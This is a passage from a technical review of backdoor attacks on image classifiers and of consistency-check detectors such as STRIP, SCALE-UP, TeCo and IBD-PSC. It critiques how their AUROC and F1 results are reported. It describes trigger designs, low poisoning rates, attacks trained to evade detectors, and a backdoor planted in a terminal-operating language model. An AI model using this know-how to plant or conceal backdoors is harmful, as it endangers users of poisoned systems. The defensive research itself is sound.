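# Detecting neural network backdoors through consistency checks, and attacks trained to evade them

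## What a backdoor is and where a detector can look for it

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training, or by editing the finished network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and the network otherwise works as its owner expects. Most research is on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. The attacker usually wants the classifier to assign every picture with the trigger to one chosen class, called the target label.

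CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a training set of 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose an attacker pastes a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the bottom right corner of 5,000 training images and relabels them as "airplane". A classifier trained normally on this set recognises frogs about as well as one trained on unaltered data, but it labels a frog as an airplane when the white square is in the corner. The frog with the square is a trigger sample, and the frog without it is a clean sample. The share of altered training images, here 10%, is the poisoning rate. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) measure how well the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on clean samples, and the ASR is the share of trigger samples that receive the target label, here "airplane".

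Later papers use the white square to reproduce BadNets, the attack that opened this line of research. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a detector of the same name, describes the attack that way. The original experiments in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used other marks: a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the corner of handwritten digits, and Post-it-sized stickers on U.S. traffic signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence. A customer who tests such a network on held-out clean images will find nothing wrong, because none of them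 carries the trigger.

### The loss that plants the backdoor

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, write the attacker's aim as a sum of two losses:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\,\mathcal{J}(C(x;\theta),y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y_t)\sim \hat{S}}\,\mathcal{J}(C(\hat{x};\theta),y_t)$$

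Here $C$ is the classifier and $\theta$ its weights. The loss $\mathcal{J}$ grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the label. The first term averages the loss over clean samples $x$ with their true labels $y$, so making it small trains the classifier to label clean frogs as frogs. The second term averages the loss over trigger samples $\hat{x}$, all with the target label $y_t$, so making it small trains the classifier to label marked frogs as airplanes. Training searches for weights that keep the sum of both terms low.

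An attacker who only supplies data does not need to write this formula down, because the victim already minimises the average loss over the whole training set. With a poisoning rate $\rho$, that average is $(1-\rho)$ times the clean term plus $\rho$ times the trigger term. In the CIFAR-10 example the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Reducing one term hardly raises the other, since almost no clean photograph has a white square in exactly that corner to contradict the false rule. Gu and colleagues ensured this in their digit experiments by choosing a corner that was always dark in the clean images.

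Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, describe a backdoored network as learning two tasks side by side, its ordinary task and the trigger task. They cite earlier findings that networks learn the trigger task much faster. Liu and colleagues suspect that training towards two targets also makes the network respond oddly to disturbed trigger samples. If so, the defender benefits from the two-target training, which the attacker can't easily give up.

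### How the backdoor gets in, and what the trigger looks like

Hou and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker controls. The weakest attacker controls only some of the training data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where a victim downloads it and trains on it. Very little poisoned data can be enough. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 altered images to a face recognition set of some 600,000 and reached an ASR above 90%, with an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. That is fewer than one image in ten thousand, so the 10% poisoning rate common in detection experiments is far higher than an attacker may need.

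A stronger attacker runs the training, for instance when a victim without enough computing power hires someone else to do it. This attacker can also change the loss, and so can train the network to evade a known detector. An attacker with access to the finished weights can skip training on poisoned data and edit the model directly. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft planted a backdoor this way in a language model that operates a computer terminal, editing fewer than ten of its neurons (*Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that the company has not seen attackers use the technique (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Two days after the work was announced, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both lead coding agents to run malicious code (*Trained to betray*,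 2026).

Triggers vary as much as the routes in, and a handful of attacks recur in nearly every test of a detector. BadNets stands for the patch, a small mark in a fixed place. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, spreads a pattern faintly over the whole picture. If $\tau$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ a small number, the trigger sample is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\tau$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ no pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range, yet every pixel may move a little.

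*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the whole image as the trigger, rather than an added pattern. The attacker lays a coarse grid of control points over the image, draws a small random shift for each point, interpolates smoothly between them, and applies the same warp to every image meant to trigger the backdoor. People found the warp hard to spot, misjudging 28% of the images in a test that mixed warped and clean ones, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier attacks. The first networks trained this way relied on pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself, and an existing defence caught them. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which a fifth of the training images received a different random warp but kept their true labels, so that only the secret warp led to the target label.

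Some attacks give each image its own trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), which later papers abbreviate as ISSBA or SSBA, uses an encoder network to hide a short string in each image as faint noise. The string represents the target label, and the noise differs from image to image. The input-aware attack, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), uses a generator network to create a separate pattern for each image. Its training includes correctly labeled images that carry patterns made for other images, so that a trigger copied from one image should fail on another.

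An attack can fit more than one of these categories. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but the pixels it changes depend on the image. Hou and colleagues classify it as sample-specific, for that reason or a similar one, while Liu and colleagues classify it as invisible.

A trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues used a Post-it, and Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses. Different people wearing those glasses in front of the camera set off the backdoor from different angles, but another pair did not. A physical trigger has to work despite changes in angle and lighting that a digital one is not exposed to, which matters for any detector that works by disturbing the image.

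### What the defender has, and what there is to inspect

Detectors differ in how much access to the model they need. With hard-label access, the defender submits an image and gets back only the predicted class, such as "airplane". With access to probabilities, the defender also gets a number for each class and can see confidence fall well before the label changes. With white-box access, the defender can read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values each layer computes, and can make altered copies of the model. At any level of access, the defender may also have some samples known to be clean, which are useful for learning how the model normally behaves and for setting the detection threshold.

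Liu and colleagues compared the requirements of seven detectors of trigger samples. Three needed white-box access and one needed probabilities. The other three worked with hard labels, but one of them also needed clean images and another assumed that the trigger was a compact patch. The third, their own method TeCo, had neither requirement. Liu and colleagues chose the criteria for the comparison, though the requirements are easy to check. IBD-PSC, from Hou and colleagues, needs white-box access and a small number of clean samples. Detection results are hard to compare without knowing what access and data each defender had.

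The defender must also decide what to judge. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), groups defences by the stage at which they act. Before training, a defender can screen the training set, splitting it into a cleaned part and a suspicious part. Given a finished model, a defender can judge whether the model as a whole is backdoored. When the model is in use, a defender can examine each input as it arrives and reject suspicious ones, which is called input-level detection.

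Someone running a model obtained from others usually has no access to its training set. They could in principle examine or repair the model, but Hou and colleagues note that such methods usually involve training or fine-tuning, which many users of third-party models lack the resources to do. They compare input-level detection to a firewall in front of the deployed model. Liu and colleagues add that a backdoor does nothing until the attacker submits a trigger sample, so the attacker has to get that sample past any check on the model's inputs. When the model sits behind a cloud service that returns only labels, input-level detection may be the last defence available.

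Because the check runs on every query, it has to be fast, and even a low false alarm rate produces false alarms all day. The backdoor also stays in the model. But defences that seem to remove a backdoor can leave other patterns able to activate it. Abad and colleagues applied defences to backdoored classifiers that cut the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, then searched for other patterns that activated the same backdoor. They found patterns that succeeded more than 90% of the time. A filter that checks only for the original white square would miss these patterns. This favours detectors that examine how the model arrives at its answer over detectors that search for a particular mark.

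### The trigger as a learned shortcut

Most methods for detecting a trigger that the detector has never seen start from one explanation of what the network has learned. Recognising a frog means combining many parts of the image, while a white square in the corner is a simple feature that, in the poisoned training set, always predicts "airplane". The network therefore learns a shortcut from the square to "airplane" that works whatever else is in the picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats triggers as ordinary spurious features, except that an attacker put them there, and they correlate with the target label in the doctored data but not in the world. *Be Persistent* (2024) calls this shortcut explanation common but informal.

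There is decent evidence for it. Huang and colleagues developed a way to find the smallest part of an image that suffices for the model's output. For each image they optimise a mask $m$ that keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with random noise, and they minimise

$$\|f(x)-f(x_{m})\|_1+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m)$$

where $x_m$ is the masked image. The first term holds the model's output steady, the second shrinks the mask and the third keeps it smooth. On CIFAR-10 models with a 5% poisoning rate, the mask for a clean image was large and lay over the main object. For three attacks with small or scattered triggers it lay on the trigger. The more surprising result came from eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, Blended and WaNet among them. There too the mask shrank to a few scattered pixels away from the object, so the model was ignoring most of the trigger as well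 as the frog. Huang and colleagues then trained new models with the triggers cut down to about 40% of the image, and the full triggers still worked about as well at test time. Their explanation, that backdoor correlations are simply easier to learn than natural ones, remains a conjecture, but the small masks are what it predicts.

In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active if and only if the trigger was present. Abad and colleagues describe the trigger's effect geometrically. If $\varphi(x)$ is the model's internal representation of an image $x$, adding the trigger moves it to $\varphi(x)+d_x$. They argue that $d_x$ points in roughly the same direction for most images. The final layer turns a shift in that direction into a large score for the target label and very little for any other. A frog image with the square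 trigger still produces some score for "frog", but the target label's score is higher.

*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) describes a simple test that follows from this. The detector copies one region of a suspicious image into several clean images, at the same position, and checks how the model labels them. If the region contains the white square, the model labels all of them as airplanes, whereas if it contains a piece of frog, the labels usually won't agree.

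Consistency checks generalise the idea. A prediction that rests on the white square should react to disturbance differently from one that rests on the frog, so a detector can disturb the input or the model, or follow the activations through the layers, and compute a consistency score that measures how stable the result is. The direction of the difference depends on what is disturbed. If the frog is blurred but the square is left intact, the "airplane" prediction survives where a clean frog's label might not. If the square is damaged, the prediction may change. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks with a fixed trigger become unreliable when the trigger's appearance or position differs from training. A trigger sample can therefore be suspiciously stable or suspiciously fragile, and each detector has to be designed around one of these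 possibilities or a mixture of the two.

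## How detectors are scored: AUROC, F1 and the false alarms they can hide

A detector gives each input a score, and the defender chooses a threshold beyond which to reject the input. TeCo, the hard-label detector from Liu and colleagues, scores an image by how much its label's robustness varies across different kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, and flags the image when the score exceeds the threshold. Researchers usually summarize thousands of such decisions with two numbers, AUROC and F1. Both can be high for a detector that would be unusable in practice, and papers that report "F1" do not all compute the same quantity.

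Each decision has one of four outcomes. A flagged trigger sample is a true positive (TP) and a missed one is a false negative (FN). A flagged clean sample is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and an accepted clean sample is a true negative (TN). Counting these over a test set gives

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

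Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of trigger samples that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really carry a trigger. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

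True negatives don't appear in it, so a detector earns no credit in F1 for letting clean inputs through.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

Suppose a detector gives more suspicious images higher scores. Three clean images score 0.49, 0.8 and 1.2, and three trigger samples score 2.2, 1.0 and 1.9. With the threshold above 2.2, the detector flags nothing. Lowering it past 2.2 and 1.9 catches two trigger samples with no false alarms. Lowering it past 1.2 adds a false alarm, and lowering it past 1.0 catches the last trigger sample. The ROC curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves through all its values. Here the curve has height 2/3 over the first third of the FPR axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it, the AUROC, is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

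Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are nine ways to pair a trigger sample with a clean one, and the trigger sample scores higher in eight of them, all except the pair of 1.0 and 1.2. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random trigger sample scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. Ties do occur with TeCo, which gives a score of exactly zero to any image whose label changes at the same severity under every corruption.

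A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. A value far below that means the score does separate trigger samples from clean ones, but in the wrong direction. STRIP, an older detector, blends other images into the suspect one and flags it if the prediction stays unusually steady. When Liu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 against the input-aware attack, its AUROC was 0.283, so predictions were usually less steady on trigger samples than on clean ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.717. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to reverse the score, because on the same dataset and architecture STRIP had an AUROC of 0.973 against a different attack, and reversing the score there would lower it to 0.027.

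Low baselines also inflate comparisons. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Xian, Wang and colleagues reported AUROC improvements of up to 300%. AUROC can't exceed 1, so an improvement that large requires a baseline far below 0.5. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, one of their baselines scored 0.21 against WaNet, while their own detector scored 0.99. The baseline separated the two groups fairly well but ranked them in the wrong order.

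### What happens when triggers are rare

AUROC compares one trigger sample with one clean sample at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common trigger samples are, but precision depends on this heavily. On a test set of 1,000 trigger samples and 1,000 clean ones, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% FPR flags 950 trigger samples and 50 clean ones, for a precision of 95%. If only one input in a thousand carries a trigger, a million inputs include 1,000 trigger samples, and the detector still catches 950 of them. But it also flags 5% of the 999,000 clean inputs, which is 49,950 false alarms. Precision drops to 950/50,900, or about 1.9%, and F1 falls from 0.95 to about 0.04, while AUROC stays the same.

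If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

For half of the alarms to be real at $\pi = 0.001$ and 95% recall, the FPR has to be about 0.1%. Most of the ROC curve describes thresholds with a higher FPR, which a defender who needs that precision could never use, yet the whole curve counts towards the AUROC.

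Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose one ranks 90% of trigger samples above every clean sample and the remaining 10% below every clean sample. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it can catch 90% of triggers with no false alarms. The other ranks 10% of clean samples above every trigger sample and the rest below every trigger sample. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% it catches no triggers, because its highest-ranked inputs are all clean. Recall at a low, fixed FPR distinguishes the two. It also fits the operator's decision, which depends on how many false alarms the service can tolerate and how many attacks the detector will stop at that rate.

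Even the FPR is an average, and it can hide a high false alarm rate on one class. Hou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.984 against WaNet on CIFAR-10 for IBD-PSC, which scores an input by how confident altered copies of the model stay in its label. Yet IBD-PSC flagged 69.2% of clean images from the target class, compared with 8.2% from the benign classes. The target class is only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so these false alarms barely lower the AUROC. Hou and colleagues conclude that their method works whether or not a clean image belongs to the target class. That fits their result for BadNets, where IBD-PSC flagged 0.2% of clean target-class images, but it's hard to reconcile with their result for WaNet. SCALE-UP, a detector that multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same, did worse in the same comparison, flagging between 54% and 94% of clean target-class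 images under all eight attacks.

### Three conventions for F1

F1 depends on a detection threshold, which researchers choose in different ways. Liu and colleagues define F1 as the best value over all possible thresholds. Finding that threshold requires labelled trigger samples from the attack under test, so the result is the highest F1 a defender could get. Hou and colleagues fix the threshold of IBD-PSC at 0.9 in advance for every attack and dataset. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present *TED-LaST*, a detector that follows activations from layer to layer. They set its threshold for each class so that about 5% of normal inputs exceed it, and they consider that rate acceptable in practice. On a service with a million clean inputs a day, it would mean about 50,000 false alarms daily.

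Applying the three conventions to the six scores from the ROC example gives three different values of F1:

| How the threshold is chosen | Convention of | Scores flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 over all thresholds | Liu and colleagues | 2.2, 1.9, 1.2, 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Preset, here "above 1" | Hou and colleagues | 2.2, 1.9, 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Capped false alarms, here none out of three | Mo and colleagues | 2.2, 1.9 | 0.80 |

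A detector with a high AUROC but a mediocre F1 often ranks inputs well but has its threshold in the wrong place. In Hou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SCALE-UP with its default settings had an AUROC of 0.969 but an F1 of 0.715 against an attack that uses physical transformations.

When a paper gives precision and F1, a reader can recover the recall by solving the F1 formula for it:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{F_1\cdot\text{precision}}{2\cdot\text{precision}-F_1}$$

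Mo and colleagues report a precision of 22.1% and an F1 of 2.5% for TeCo on CIFAR-10 against Adap-Patch, an attack whose poisoned data make trigger samples resemble clean ones inside the network. Solving the F1 formula for recall gives 0.0055/0.417, or about 1.3%. The test used 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean samples, so TeCo caught about 13 trigger samples. At 22.1% precision, it must have flagged about 60 inputs in all, including about 47 false alarms, for an FPR of 4.7%, close to the 5% target. A clean image in this test was therefore more than three times as likely as a trigger sample to be flagged, which is a worse result than the precision alone suggests.

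### An F1 column that seems to contain accuracy

The lowest F1 values that Liu and colleagues report, including 0.526 for STRIP against three attacks, are impossible under their own definition, which takes the best F1 over all thresholds. Their CIFAR-10 test set had 10,000 clean images and 9,000 trigger samples. One of the available thresholds always flags everything, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 9,000/19,000. The F1 at that threshold is 18,000/28,000, or 0.643, so the best F1 can't be lower than that.

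The value 0.526 is the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing, since 10,000 of the 19,000 samples are clean. Accuracy is the share of all samples, clean and trigger, that the detector classifies correctly. The lowest value on GTSRB, 0.501, also matches a detector that flags nothing, since 12,630 of the 25,200 images in that test set are clean.

The error rates in the supplement support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues report there that FreqDetector, which looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency spectrum, missed every WaNet trigger on one CIFAR-10 model and raised no false alarms. A detector with no true positives has an F1 of zero, but the main results list FreqDetector's F1 in this case as 0.526.

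They also report F1 scores and accuracies that match to four digits in all six experiments. Two of these experiments test TeCo against an attack trained to evade it. Recalculating from the error rates reported for those two gives the same accuracies, 0.890 and 0.914, but the usual F1 formula gives 0.892 and 0.911.

A plausible cause is that the software was set to compute "micro-averaged" F1, which treats clean and trigger as two classes and pools the counts for both. Every mistake is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. This is an inference from the published numbers. The README for TeCo's code, hosted on GitHub by CGCL-codes, covers how to run the detector but not how to compute F1. The documentation for a second version, BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.teco*, lists thresholds, true and false positive rates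 and AUC among the recorded results, but not F1.

STRIP's three values of 0.526 don't match the error rates in the supplement, which are those of a detector that flags everything. Such a detector would have an accuracy of 0.474 and an F1 of 0.643. Perhaps one of the two calculations reversed the direction of STRIP's score.

The distinction hardly matters for TeCo, since accuracy and F1 are close when a detector works well on a nearly balanced test set. It matters for the weak results of TeCo's competitors, which look worse as accuracies than they would as best F1 scores. Liu and colleagues' claimed 14% lead in F1 is best read as a lead in accuracy, but their claimed 10% lead in AUROC is unaffected. Hou and colleagues report the same AUROC of 0.364 and F1 of 0.526 for STRIP against ISSBA on CIFAR-10 as Liu and colleagues, although the two teams used different network architectures. Hou and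 colleagues may have copied the pair, in which case their F1 column mixes an accuracy with real F1 scores.

### Choosing a threshold before any attack arrives

A defender has to set a deployed detector's threshold before seeing a trigger. Liu and colleagues tested several ways to do this for TeCo and compared their accuracy. The simplest uses no data and flags every input that scores above 1. Its accuracy averaged about 0.79 but varied a lot between datasets. With convolutional networks, it was 0.92 on GTSRB and 0.65 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. TeCo's average AUROC on the same Tiny-ImageNet model was 0.969, so it ranked triggered inputs above clean ones very well, and the low accuracy came from the threshold.

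TeCo's designers stress that it can run without clean samples, but using clean data fixed most of this problem. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold to the mean score of some clean images, accuracy on the Tiny-ImageNet model rose by thirty percentage points to 0.96, even with a single clean image. The mean is still an odd choice of threshold, because the detector would flag half of all clean inputs if their scores were spread evenly around it. It works only when most clean images score below the average and a few outliers pull the average up.

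A defender can also tune the threshold on a known attack and hope it works on others. With the threshold tuned on BadNets, TeCo missed only 5% of trigger samples from six other attacks on CIFAR-10, but it flagged 15% of clean images. The right threshold also depends on whether the model has a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored GTSRB models to a clean one, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images. They suggest using this as a test for backdoored models, but someone who installs the filter as a precaution on a clean model would have about half of their inputs rejected.

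Xian and colleagues start from the false alarms instead. They treat detection as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the input comes from the clean distribution. The alternative is only that it does not, since the defender has no idea what trigger samples look like. The aim is to maximise recall while keeping the FPR at or below a limit $\alpha$ that the defender picks, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion. The defender scores $n$ clean validation samples and chooses the threshold $\lambda$ so that

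$$\hat F(\lambda)=1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat F(\lambda)$ is the share of validation scores at or below $\lambda$. Without the square root, the rule would simply flag the top $\alpha$ of the validation scores. The extra margin allows for bad luck in the sample. The chance that the observed share differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ at any threshold is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true FPR is then no more than $\alpha$.

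The margin is large for realistic amounts of data. It is 0.043 with 1,000 clean samples (Xian and colleagues' default) and $\delta=0.05$. A defender who wants an FPR of at most 5% therefore has to set the threshold above 99.3% of the validation scores, and the theorem doesn't cover limits below about 4.3%. For those, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the highest validation score, which limits the FPR more tightly than their theorem shows. The true FPR can exceed 0.3% only if all 1,000 clean samples missed the top 0.3% of scores, which has a probability of $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. By the same reasoning, about 3,000 clean samples are enough for the 0.1% FPR needed when triggers are rare, although a threshold that high may let many triggers through.

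The guarantee holds only if future clean inputs come from the same distribution as the validation samples. This condition fails if customers start to send different kinds of pictures. The scores must also be continuous, and TeCo's are not, because they have ties. Most importantly, the theorem does not guarantee recall, since a score that ignores the input and returns a random number also satisfies it.

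To get a good score, Xian and colleagues solved a simplified case with normally distributed data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed vector to the input. There the backdoored classifier determines the trigger uniquely, and the best possible score is a likelihood ratio. Real networks don't meet these assumptions, so their practical detector measures how far an input's internal representation $\varphi(x)$ lies from the clean average $\mu$:

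$$s(x)=(\varphi(x)-\mu)^\top M^{-1}(\varphi(x)-\mu)$$

The matrix $M$ is the covariance of the clean representations, adjusted so that it can be inverted safely when there are few samples. In tests with ten image attacks, the measured FPR closely followed the chosen limit. However, on GTSRB the AUROC was 0.99 against six of the attacks but only 0.76 against SIG and 0.71 against TaCT, so a defender could keep false alarms to the chosen limit and still miss much of an attack.

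### Trigger samples that fail

No attack works every time, so evaluators have to either count or discard the trigger samples that don't receive the target label. If the model still labels an image of a frog with the trigger as a frog, it probably does so for the same reasons as it would without the trigger, and a consistency check has little to detect. If the test set counts that image as a positive, the detector is scored as missing an attack when it accepts the image, even though the model classified it correctly.

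Liu and colleagues' 9,000 CIFAR-10 trigger samples are apparently all the test images outside the target class. Their BadNets attack had an ASR of 95%, so about 450 of those samples would have failed. Including them distorts the scores slightly, but the distortion grows quickly as the ASR falls. One attack that Mo and colleagues built on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 69.7%. If its failed triggers count as positives, a detector that perfectly separates successful triggers from clean inputs but can't tell failed ones from clean inputs has an AUROC of 0.697 + 0.303 × 0.5, or 0.85. Its recall at a 5% FPR is only 71%.

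An attack can seem to evade a detector just by failing more often. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of BadNets to get past TeCo, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.67 in one setting, but the attack's ASR also fell, from 95% to 30%. If the test counted failed triggers, a detector that caught every working trigger with no false alarms would have scored about 0.65. The drop in AUROC alone is therefore not evidence that any working trigger got through.

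Discarding the failures solves this problem but has a small drawback. A failed trigger sample is still a sign that someone is trying to use the backdoor, and an operator may want to know about it.

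## Checking whether a prediction survives changes to the input

The simplest consistency checks don't modify the model or require white-box access. The defender submits an image and altered copies of it, then compares the model's predictions. The methods differ in how they alter the image and which pattern of predictions they treat as suspicious.

### Blending in other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relied on the fact that early triggers worked on any picture. If a white square makes a network label every image "airplane", a photo of a frog with that square should still be labeled "airplane" when another picture half hides the frog.

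The defender makes $N$ copies of the suspect image, blends a different clean image into each, and runs the model on all of them. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), which extends the procedure beyond images, measures the randomness of the answers by their Shannon entropy. If $p_c(x_n)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for the $n$-th copy, the score is

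$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_c(x_n)\log_2 p_c(x_n)$$

A copy contributes 0.14 bits of entropy if the model labels it "airplane" with 98% probability and "bird" with 2%, and 2 bits if the model divides its probability evenly among four classes. The model spreads its probability in the second way when clean frog images are blended with trucks and ships. STRIP flags an input when the average entropy falls below a threshold that the defender sets using clean images.

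STRIP works well against fixed triggers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 0.989 for it against BadNets on CIFAR-10 in *SCALE-UP*. But it scored only 0.475 against WaNet and 0.498 against ISSBA, which is no better than guessing. In both attacks, the pixel changes depend on the original image, so blending in a second image probably disrupts the trigger too.

A fixed trigger can also evade STRIP if it works only on images of one class. When Guo and colleagues trained such a backdoor, STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.617 because the blended copies no longer looked like the class on which the trigger works.

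STRIP's performance also depends on the network. On ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC for STRIP against the input-aware attack of 0.421 on a convolutional network and 0.944 on a transformer. The general claim that STRIP "fails on sample-specific triggers" is therefore wrong for this transformer.

### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP needs only the model's predicted labels, not its probabilities, and it brightens the image instead of using a second one. The defender multiplies the original pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn and caps the results at 1. A pixel at 0.2 becomes 0.6 at the first step and 1 from the second step on. A white square is already at the maximum, so it stays unchanged while the frog turns into blotches of pure colour. By the last step, every pixel value that started above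 about 0.09 has reached the maximum. This saturation later led other researchers to scale the model's parameters instead.

The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label. Guo and colleagues call it scaled prediction consistency (SPC):

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\},\qquad S=\{3,5,7,9,11\}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the predicted label, and the indicator is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. A marked frog still classified as an "airplane" in all five copies scores 1, while a clean frog still classified as a "frog" only at factor 3 scores 0.2. The detector flags an input when its SPC exceeds a threshold $T$.

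The idea came from an experiment with the BadNets and ISSBA attacks on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues brightened images and tracked each model's confidence in its original prediction. In a model without a backdoor, confidence fell for images with and without the trigger. In the backdoored models, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for images with the trigger.

With five copies, SPC can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Moving $T$ from 0.65 to 0.75 therefore changes nothing, and the defender has only five distinct thresholds, apart from those that flag everything or nothing. If 8% of clean images keep their label in all five copies, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 8%, which is a serious limit where triggers are rare.

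Some classes also survive brightening better than others, which produces false alarms concentrated on those classes. For defenders with some clean images, Guo and colleagues added a variant that takes the predicted class into account. They compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of SPC over the clean images of each class (100 per class in their tests). Their formula for the new score is $\mathrm{SPC}(x)-\mu_{\hat y}/\sigma_{\hat y}$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and they say that they also balance the two terms automatically. The usual way to standardise a score would be

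$$\frac{\mathrm{SPC}(x)-\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

and the published formula may be a misprint of it. Either version has the intended effect. Suppose two images both have an SPC of 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2 for both classes. If the first class averages 0.8 and the second 0.2, the standardised scores are 1 and 4, so the image from the normally fragile class is the more suspicious one.

On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's average AUROC over six attacks was 0.928 without clean data and 0.933 with it, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. Without clean data, it scored 0.918 against WaNet and 0.945 against ISSBA, while STRIP did no better than chance on either. SCALE-UP's lowest score was 0.816, against a trigger built from an adversarial perturbation (a pattern computed to push images towards the target label). When the model processed the brightened copies in one batch, checking an image took only about 5%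 longer than classifying it.

A useful comparison for these averages is a detector that knows the target label and flags every input the model gives that label. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model and an attack that always works, this detector catches every trigger sample and flags a tenth of clean images. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. SCALE-UP works without knowing the target label, which is an achievement, but on CIFAR-10 a score near 0.95 doesn't show that it can tell a trigger sample from a genuine airplane. The high false alarm rates that Hou and colleagues found for SCALE-UP on clean target-class images suggest that it often can't. Perhaps some backdoored models label most overexposed images as "airplane", which would make the prediction for a genuine airplane as stable as the prediction for a frog image with the trigger.

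### A theorem about brightened triggers

Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, for a model much simpler than a deep network. A kernel regression labels an input $z$ according to its similarity to every training sample, here $K(u,v)=e^{-2\gamma\|u-v\|^2}$ with $\gamma>0$. Let $N_b$ be the number of clean training samples $x_i$ and $N_p$ the number of poisoned ones $x'_j$. The model's score for the target label is then

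$$\phi_t(z)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y_t}K(z,x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}K(z,x'_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}K(z,x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}K(z,x'_j)}$$

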